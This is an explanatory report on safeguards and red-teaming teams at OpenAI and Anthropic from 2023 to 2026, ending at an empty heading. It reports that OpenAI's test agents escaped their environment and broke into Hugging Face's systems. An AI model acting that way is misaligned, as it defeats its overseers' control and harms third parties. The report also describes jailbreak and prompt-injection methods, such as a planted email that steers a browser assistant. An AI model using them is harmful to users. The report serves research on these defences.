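# Safeguards and red-teaming teams at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

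## What safeguards and red teams do, and where robustness research was done before 2023

Safeguards and red-teaming teams at AI companies try to keep people from misusing the companies' models, and attack those models to learn where the protection fails. They work at frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own, and that can now also run code, browse the web and send messages for a user. Chemistry knowledge that helps a student can also help a poisoner, and a developer with millions of users cannot vet each of them. Developers instead train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor use and ban accounts. These measures against misuse of a deployed model are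 called safeguards.

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier developers set up or enlarged safeguards and red-teaming teams and brought in well-known academics to staff or oversee them. Several of these academics came from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The field is mainly concerned with robustness, meaning how well a model or defence holds up when someone is trying to make it fail. By 2023 the field was well over a decade old, and most of its research had been done in universities.

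### Five jobs under one name

"Safety team" can refer to at least five kinds of work, and the people who do one of them often could not do another.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a safeguards team that writes the usage policy for the company's Claude models, advises the staff who train them, and runs classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block the harmful ones. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that run alongside the conversation. If one of them detects a probable attempt to write malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering.

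A red team attacks its own organisation's system to find weaknesses before others do. In the simplest case, its members try to get past the refusals and classifiers that their colleagues have built. Companies also pay outsiders to do some of this work. Anthropic, for example, has a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reported flaws.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is also often called red teaming, but its purpose is to find out what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, whether or not a filter would catch the request. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does this for the company's newest models, mainly in biology, cyber operations and autonomy. Its leader, Logan Graham, told Goldman (2025) for *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that a traditional security red team protects an organisation from outside attackers, while his group is meant to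 protect society from the company's own products. OpenAI uses the name Preparedness for its work on measuring and containing catastrophic risks from its models. Developers publish much of what these tests find in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

Enforcing the usage rules is more like fraud investigation than machine learning research. Anthropic's staff look for unusual spikes in account activity, follow hacker forums, and use a method they call hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an account running an influence operation, for example, even if each message looks innocent on its own.

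Alignment research aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, and addresses dangers that can arise without a human attacker. Fortune (2024) used the term "AGI safety" for related work at OpenAI on techniques to ensure that a future artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most economically valuable work) does not pose catastrophic risks, including by escaping human control.

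This report covers building safeguards, attacking them, testing for dangerous capabilities and enforcing the rules, all of which concern misuse. It includes alignment research only where a company or a witness counts alignment staff together with staff who do this work. The categories overlap, since refusal training is both a safeguard and alignment work. They are based on function, and no company's organisation chart follows them exactly. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, writes rules, tests models and closes accounts.

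### Attacks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user might wrap a request for a dangerous recipe in a spy story, or spread it over a long conversation. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material the model reads, to make it act against its user. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's mail may open a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker is working against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Jailbreaks mostly yield content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections typically leak a particular person's data or misuse their accounts.

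An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of that defence. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks takes little effort, but it can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence against prompt injection called Spotlighting, which marks off the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. The researchers then ran a search in which a language model repeatedly proposed variations on an attack and the program kept the ones that worked best, and the success rate rose above 95 percent. One attack that worked against a similar defence presented the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

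Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. If a tester applies a jailbreak to 100 harmful requests, sends each one once, and the model complies with 20, the attack success rate is 20 percent. The rate is harder to interpret when the tester may try each request more than once and counts it as a success if any try works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a request that works one time in a hundred, 392 tries raise the success rate to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent, even though the model's safety has not changed.

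In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that had reported 89 percent success for its own jailbreaking method and 31 percent for an older one. The study had drawn 392 answers per request with the new method and only one with the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. They drew 50 answers to each request at a setting that makes the model's output more random, and got a success rate of 83 percent. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

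The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, is another source of error. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly flags failures on the first and does the reverse on the second. Attack success rates reported without the number of tries, the requests and the judge are therefore hard to interpret, and such rates from different companies cannot be compared directly.

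### The field before 2023

Early work in adversarial machine learning dealt with small models and narrow tasks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace it from a 2004 study on getting spam past a mail filter to the image classifiers of the 2010s. Researchers typically studied adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) defines as inputs modified very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. For example, a photograph of a cat with faint noise added still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier labels it "guacamole".

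With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a common rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, too little for most viewers to notice. Within that limit, he looked for the image that made the classifier's error as large as possible. If he had the model on his own machine, he could use calculus to compute how the error changed with each pixel, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increased it, pull back any pixel that had passed the limit, and repeat. Nasr and colleagues recall in their short history of the field that simple algorithms of this kind broke defences far more reliably than any human could. Researchers regularly broke defences that had appeared at leading conferences, and papers from 2018 and 2020 each broke several at once.

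Robustness research before 2023 did not require a company's cooperation, because the models were small enough for a university laboratory to train or their makers had put them online for anyone to download. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) names Aleksander Madry's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Matthias Bethge's at the University of Tübingen, and the Trusted AI group at IBM Research as leading groups. IBM released a free software library of attacks and defences. Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory until it merged with DeepMind in 2023, published research on image classifiers much as a university department would. The 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a public contest for attacks and defences.

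Some robustness research before 2023 covered language models. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a large and growing literature on attacking and hardening them, though most of it relied on automatic attacks with answers that could be checked automatically, or on changes too small to alter a text's meaning. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes attacks on trained models as a substantial part of machine learning security research before large language models arrived. Few people doing that research had to consider what a paying customer might do with the system.

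### What outsiders can no longer see

Outside researchers lost much of what the older experiments depended on when they turned to commercial language models, because the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stay on the developer's servers. White-box access means having the weights and being able to compute with them, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders have only black-box access to most leading commercial models.

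Outside researchers also have to test more than the model itself. Rando and colleagues point out that developers surround their models with filters and other processing, and update the whole system without announcing it. When a jailbreak stops working, a researcher cannot tell whether the company has retrained the model, added a classifier or merely blocked that phrase, and a colleague who wants to repeat the experiment may find that the system no longer exists. Anthropic writes that its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) while interfering as little as possible with harmless use. Outside researchers cannot check whether a classifier achieves this in deployment, because they have no access to user traffic.

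Secrecy is only part of the problem, and Rando and colleagues spend more of their paper on the rest. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Jailbreaks have no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, since they can be any text of any length. Text is also discrete, so the pixel-shifting method works poorly on it, and skilled people still outperform automated attacks. These problems would remain even if every developer published its weights. As a result, a university group with plenty of computing power and good mathematics has lost some of its old advantage.

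Outside researchers can still study models with public weights, as Chouldechova and colleagues did, or develop an attack on such a model and try it on a closed one. Nasr and colleagues drew more than 500 participants to an online red-teaming contest. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for assessments from inside the company. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get access to some of OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blog's author welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive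 had promised.

Publication practices also changed. Researchers who broke a defence that existed only in a conference paper could publish their method at once, because doing so put no one at risk. A flaw in a product with millions of users calls for responsible disclosure, which means telling the system's owner first and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Rando and colleagues grant that layered and partly secret defences have protected users, but they worry that the same secrecy prevents the rigorous, repeatable tests needed to measure how good the defences are.

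### Counting people from outside

If part of the research did move into the companies, their staff numbers should reflect it. Companies seldom publish staff numbers by function, and the several kinds of evidence available have different flaws.

Sworn testimony carries the most weight, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. It became available in 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (The Verge Today, 2026), a repost of a live update from the court, summarizes testimony from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter listed teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. The update does not make clear which of these teams the headline figure covers, so it cannot be used as a count of safeguards staff alone. Testimony is also selective, because lawyers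 choose the questions and each side chooses its witnesses. Musk's side, for example, called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Headcounts in the press are more specific but harder to check. Goldman reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had "about 15 researchers", without saying where the number came from. The figure is still useful because it has a date and refers to one named group. It leaves out the separate Safeguards team, so it is far below the size of Anthropic's whole effort against misuse.

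Company posts are good evidence of what a team does but not of how large it is. Anthropic's post about its Safeguards team lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, but it gives no headcount and ends with an invitation to apply. The company also had outside specialists in terrorism, child safety and other fields test its policies, and a staff count may not include such people.

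Job advertisements show what roles a company wants to fill, and roughly when, but not whether it filled them. The company may leave a post open for a year, withdraw it, or give it to an existing employee. One notice can also cover several vacancies, and a vacancy may exist only because somebody left. A series of notices for a new kind of work is decent evidence of intent, but the number of notices is a poor measure of hiring or team growth.

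Author lists are public, dated and easy to count, but they miss everyone whose work stays inside the company, and the employer printed under a name can mislead. Rando and colleagues' paper lists two of its four authors under Anthropic, but one of those two gives a contact address at ETH Zurich, the Swiss university. The paper first circulated in February 2025 and appeared in a conference volume in 2026, so a printed affiliation might describe either date. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) state in the contributor notes to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that one participant had moved from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to DeepMind since the July 2022 workshop behind the report.

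Even an accurate headcount quickly goes out of date when teams are reorganized. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice president for research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Counts of "safety staff" from before and after that month may differ even if nobody joined or left.

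## OpenAI: Safety Systems and Preparedness

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI had at least five teams whose work included safety. It closed three of them, and in August 2026 it was disputing a newspaper report that it had closed a fourth. Safety Systems, the team that builds the safeguards for OpenAI's products, stayed open throughout, but two of its heads left the company.

### Three teams in place of one

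OpenAI originally had a trust and safety division, the usual name at internet companies for staff who write and enforce rules for users. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. That December, The Information reported that OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, a repost of a short item from The Verge. Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of the company's models. Superalignment was to find ways to align AI systems more intelligent than people. Preparedness was to assess the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on.

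OpenAI divided safety work among three teams roughly by how far off each danger seemed. Safety Systems dealt with current misuse of ChatGPT, Preparedness with the harm people might do with the next models, and Superalignment with future superintelligent AI.

The Preparedness team worked from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI introduced in December 2023. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics and business of AI, the framework concentrated on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor whose laboratory was one of the leading groups in adversarial robustness research. His job at OpenAI was more about measuring what models could do than about making them resist attack.

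### The closures, and the team that stayed

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team when it announced it, but Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. As he left, Leike publicly criticized OpenAI, saying it had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

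In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led a team called AGI Readiness, also resigned, and OpenAI moved his staff into other departments. Part of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage did not say where the other staff were going (Fortune, 2024). He gave constraints on publishing as one reason for leaving, but he worked on policy, so his complaint is not evidence that OpenAI was holding back research on attacks and defences.

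In February 2026, OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, but he had left by August.

None of these three teams was responsible for filtering requests or breaking into products, so closing them did little direct harm to OpenAI's defences against misuse. Safety Systems did most of that work. Lilian Weng led it until she left OpenAI in 2024. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, replaced her. The Next Web says his work covered model alignment, rule-based rewards (written rules by which a program grades a model's answers during training) and the tests for dangerous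 capabilities that Preparedness depended on. The work of Safety Systems and Preparedness therefore overlapped well before the two teams merged.

### The changes at the head of Preparedness

Madry ran Preparedness for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it. The Information reported the move days before a group of US senators wrote to chief executive Sam Altman about safety at the company. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who had any power. This is one person's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with Weng still running Safety Systems at the time.

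Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. In April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had left the post three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a team building health-care applications. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that preparedness work was now spread across multiple teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The spokesperson said governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose leadership rotated in one-year terms. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and oversaw all decisions about which protections a model needed.

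OpenAI published a second version of the Preparedness Framework that same week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but pointed out that the company had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Tests without this training may understate a model's danger, because someone determined to improve the model could get better results from it. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions were not "very fair".

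About nine months after Candela stepped aside, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants on X that it would be stressful. He wanted someone who could get advanced cyber tools to defenders while keeping them from attackers, do something similar for biology, and help the company gain confidence that systems that can improve themselves are safe.

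The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026. Because he came from another frontier developer, his hiring did not increase the number of experienced people in the industry.

### About 200 people

The best available figure for the size of OpenAI's whole safety effort is about 200 people. It comes from The Verge Today's summary of Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against the company. Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's major safety decisions.

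Of the groups he listed, Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, Preparedness on its framework, and the model policy team on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The remaining groups handled alignment and investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done.

If the figure of 200 includes everyone on that list, fewer than 200 people worked on safeguards and red teaming. The figure also predates that summer's reorganisation and departures.

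Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left. His figure can't be compared with the later figure of 200 to measure staff growth, because he counted a narrow group concerned with future systems, while Kolter's list includes guardrails, model policy and investigations, which Kokotajlo left out. Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months when he gave his figure, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for the latest departures.

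His numbers support only the smaller claim that one group shrank by nearly half during 2024. OpenAI may well have been hiring for Safety Systems over the same months, since it had far more users to protect and more products to test. Its safety staff therefore probably grew, but this is undocumented because no known count from 2023 or 2024 uses Kolter's definition.

### Outside testers and automated attackers

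A staff count also leaves out the many people outside the company who red-team OpenAI's models. In September 2023, OpenAI openly invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool it could draw on at various stages of a model's development. It sought expertise in chemistry, law, linguistics, political science and child safety as well as computer security. This range is useful because someone who is good at getting a model to discuss chemistry often cannot tell whether the chemistry it describes would work.

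OpenAI promised to pay members for each project and said the commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year. Members could still publish their own research, but the company told them that red-teaming projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely, so academics who joined would see a model before its release but might never be able to write about it.

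OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and reported more than 100 for GPT-4o the following year. These are counts of participants, some of whom may have spent only a few hours on the work, so they cannot be added to Kolter's 200.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a red-teaming campaign. Staff first decide which risks matter most for the model and choose testers to suit. They give the testers access to a version of the model, instructions and a way to record what they find, then turn the results into tests that the company can repeat on later models. One difficulty, the researchers write, is that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

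Red-teaming by people is also slow, and OpenAI has tried to automate part of it. An attacker program that learns by trial and error tends to repeat one successful trick with small changes. Asking a language model for a list of different attacks gives more variety, but many of the attacks fail. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao, Heidecke and Weng divided the task in two. They first had a language model produce a wide range of attack goals and a way to check whether each had been met. They then trained a second model to reach each goal, rewarding it both for succeeding and for using a different method from its earlier attempts. They tested this approach on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Two of the four were the outgoing and incoming heads of Safety Systems, so the team's leaders were still publishing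 attack methods at that point.

In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker for testing Atlas, its web browser with a built-in assistant that can act for the user. The attacker writes a prompt injection, and a simulator runs the assistant against it. The attacker then receives a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions and uses it to improve the next attempt. In one example, it planted an email that led the assistant to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the assistant against attacks it found this way. Outside researchers can also plant emails, but they can't read the assistant's full reasoning after each failure, which gives researchers inside the company an advantage in this kind of work. OpenAI still said it did not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

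OpenAI has since given outsiders other kinds of access. In April 2026 it launched a Safety Fellowship for external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. The November agreements, which let Apollo Research and others assess OpenAI from inside, go further than the original network did.

### Safety moves into research

The July 2026 reorganisation put OpenAI's safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems. Wired broke the story, and PYMNTS also covered it in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). According to The Next Web, the reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety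 organisation under a research lead.

According to Engadget, Chen's aim was to give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model after it is trained can recommend a filter or a delay but can no longer change what went into training. Critics answered that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

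OpenAI planned the merger before it knew that agents built on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the field. PYMNTS published its story about the merger on July 12. OpenAI's incident report, released in August, dates the attack to July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible.

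Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, then left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Commercial executives also left in those weeks, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One person told Axios that people saw the exits as an overdue clearing-out of weak managers. That might explain some of them, but the source was anonymous and the remark covered sales and operations executives as well as safety staff.

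### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and moved responsibility for biological, cyber and other risks to senior staff in existing teams. Many other outlets covered the story, including Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

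OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web received the same statement, added the denial to the top of its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

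In both accounts, OpenAI kept doing the work but divided it by subject and gave each subject to a senior person. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. It also reported that Scandinaro was staying but now worked on the implications of self-improving AI, after only about five months in charge of Preparedness. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not deny a restructuring and said it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

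The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the people who do this work still form a team. The spokesperson named Jain, who was responsible for all of Safety Systems, and did not name anyone whose only job was to lead Preparedness, which supports the Financial Times's account. But OpenAI had already described preparedness work as spread over several teams in April 2025, and a year later Kolter still listed a Preparedness team in court. A team at OpenAI can apparently keep its name while other teams do much of its work, so both sides may have been describing the same structure. The best-supported change is that Preparedness had its own head in early July, when Engadget noted that he was still in post, but seems not to have had one by mid-August.

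Defenders of a central team argue that staff who work on making a model more capable want to release it, so someone outside their group has to be able to object. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* describes such a team as a counterweight. A central team can also consider several dangers together. A biologist and a cyber specialist might each find a model tolerable if neither noticed that it could break into a laboratory's computers to get the biological data it lacked. Finally, a central team makes it clearer who is responsible. The Next Web argued that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own employees could point to a named team after a bad decision, whereas OpenAI had not said which senior people now had that duty.

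Supporters of spreading the work across teams reply that a central team is often too far from the models. Its members assess systems that other people built, sometimes too late to change much, and colleagues can file their warnings with a central office and then forget them. Cyber specialists who sit with the engineers training the model can see a dangerous skill emerging and address it during training. Many security departments have reorganised this way and considered it an improvement.

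The events of that summer do not settle the argument. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July even though OpenAI had a central Preparedness team at the time. In August, after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's cyber abilities, so it still took at least one important precaution under the new arrangement. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and the people involved may have been following procedures the old team had written.

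The argument about accountability also probably overstates the old team's authority. According to the spokesperson in 2025, decisions about which protections a model needed went through the Safety Advisory Group, with the board's committee above it. If those bodies still have the information and the power to stop a release, losing a separate Preparedness team matters less. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI's 2025 framework described the advisory group's role without naming its members. The group's membership deserves at least as much attention as what happened to the team.

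### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI responded to the attack most clearly by changing how it trained and tested models. It moved parts of Astra's testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on who could use the model's strongest capabilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September the company gave Astra the framework's "Critical" rating for cyber capability, its first such rating for any model. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), the rating means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened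 protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

Stopping malicious users and containing AI agents are different problems. Filters and account bans are meant for the first, but at Hugging Face there was no malicious user, only agents that OpenAI was testing. Containing agents requires secure test environments, monitoring of their actions and a reliable way to shut them down. Judging by the titles on its *Safety* news page, OpenAI worked on both problems in the autumn. In October it published posts on deceptive influence operations and on detecting misalignment in its most capable models, and on November 9 it introduced Control Room, which it presented as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

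OpenAI's relations with its safety researchers got worse in the same period. Around the start of October it dismissed three of them, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three argued in a published letter to OpenAI's leadership that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whether or not the three broke the rules, such fear would be a problem for a company that relies on its employees to find dangerous flaws. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, also resigned in early October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough, and called for safeguards closer to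 those in aviation or nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

Madry returned to OpenAI later that month. He had left in May to work on how AI could be useful in the economy. He wrote on X that progress had entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to come back and work on the pace and consequences of that progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. Neither man gave Madry's job title or mentioned a team.

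## Anthropic: the Safeguards organisation and its research team

Anthropic's Safeguards organisation did most of the company's work against misuse, from writing the rules for Claude to closing accounts. In early 2025 Anthropic announced a research team that would work closely with Safeguards. The team had just produced Constitutional Classifiers, a new kind of filter, and within months Anthropic was running it on its strongest models. The team's leader resigned in February 2026, and it is unclear who replaced him.

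### The organisation and the team of ten

The Safeguards organisation does much of its work before a release. Its staff tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer and concluded that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, according to Anthropic, they built new ways to detect this and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. They also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support company, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm, so that it would not refuse to talk or misread what they meant. In response to tests of when Claude might give outdated answers, they added a banner during the 2024 US election that sent people with voting questions to an authoritative source.

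Little of this resembles academic robustness research, which was the research team's job. Anthropic announced the Safeguards Research Team on its Alignment Science blog after the Constitutional Classifiers paper came out. The team had ten members at the time, not counting the wider Safeguards organisation. Mrinank Sharma led the team, and eight of the other nine members had written the paper with him: Scott Goodfriend, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. Only Erik Jones had not, so Anthropic was mostly naming a group that already worked together.

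The team planned to study jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and ways of monitoring models for misuse and misalignment. Its members expected to learn quickly from the Safeguards organisation whether their ideas worked in a real product. University researchers rarely get that kind of feedback because they lack access to user traffic.

### How the classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person, but one that works on nearly all of them would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

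The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should allow and block. The chemical weapons list, for example, allows explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. The rules for harmless content matter as much as those for harmful content, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry tends to block all chemistry.

The researchers then generated the training examples with a version of Claude that lacked the usual training to refuse. It wrote questions covering every category in the constitution and answered them. Other programs translated and paraphrased the results or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers added harmless questions written by contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate a new training set without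 waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

Two classifiers are trained on these examples. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt before Claude answers. It is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with Claude, since the output classifier might miss a coded answer. The output classifier estimates after every token of Claude's answer how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold.

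Because users see the text as Claude writes it, the system cannot wait for the end of an answer, and it cannot take back an interruption. One high score anywhere therefore decides the outcome. The researchers built this into the training. At token *T*, they calculated the classifier's prediction as

*p* = (1 − *ω*) × *s*_*T* + *ω* × max(*s*_1, …, *s*_*T*)

Here *s*_*T* is the score at that token and the maximum is the highest score so far. They started *ω* at 0 so that the classifier learned from every token and training stayed stable, then raised it steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through. After that, only the highest score counted, as it does in use.

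### The red-teaming trial

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by paying outsiders up to $15,000 a report to break it. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and estimates that 183 of them took an active part over two months. Participants had to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A grading program compared each answer with answers from an unguarded model and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much of the harmful detail.

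None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six with all their reports combined.

This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but Anthropic could not have sold it because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on the company's website. A filter that refuses that much will also block many attacks that a usable filter would let through.

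The trial may also have understated or overstated the danger in smaller ways. Participants were paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. But the most successful participants often exploited the grading program rather than getting past the filter. Some asked questions so innocently that harmless answers still scored points, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. The often-quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours of testing is the low end of an estimated range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the researchers concede that self-reported hours may have inflated it.

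One report seemed to show a complete bypass of the system. The output classifier had worked, but a bug in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged the response. An outside researcher who saw only the answers could easily have blamed the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what their results would mean for a real attacker. They assumed, based on their best participant's record, that the attacker would have a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer to each step of a process. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. The researchers call this calculation illustrative, and it depends heavily on the steps being independent. An attacker who finds one good trick will probably reuse it on the next step, and can look up some of the missing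 steps elsewhere.

### A version that people could use

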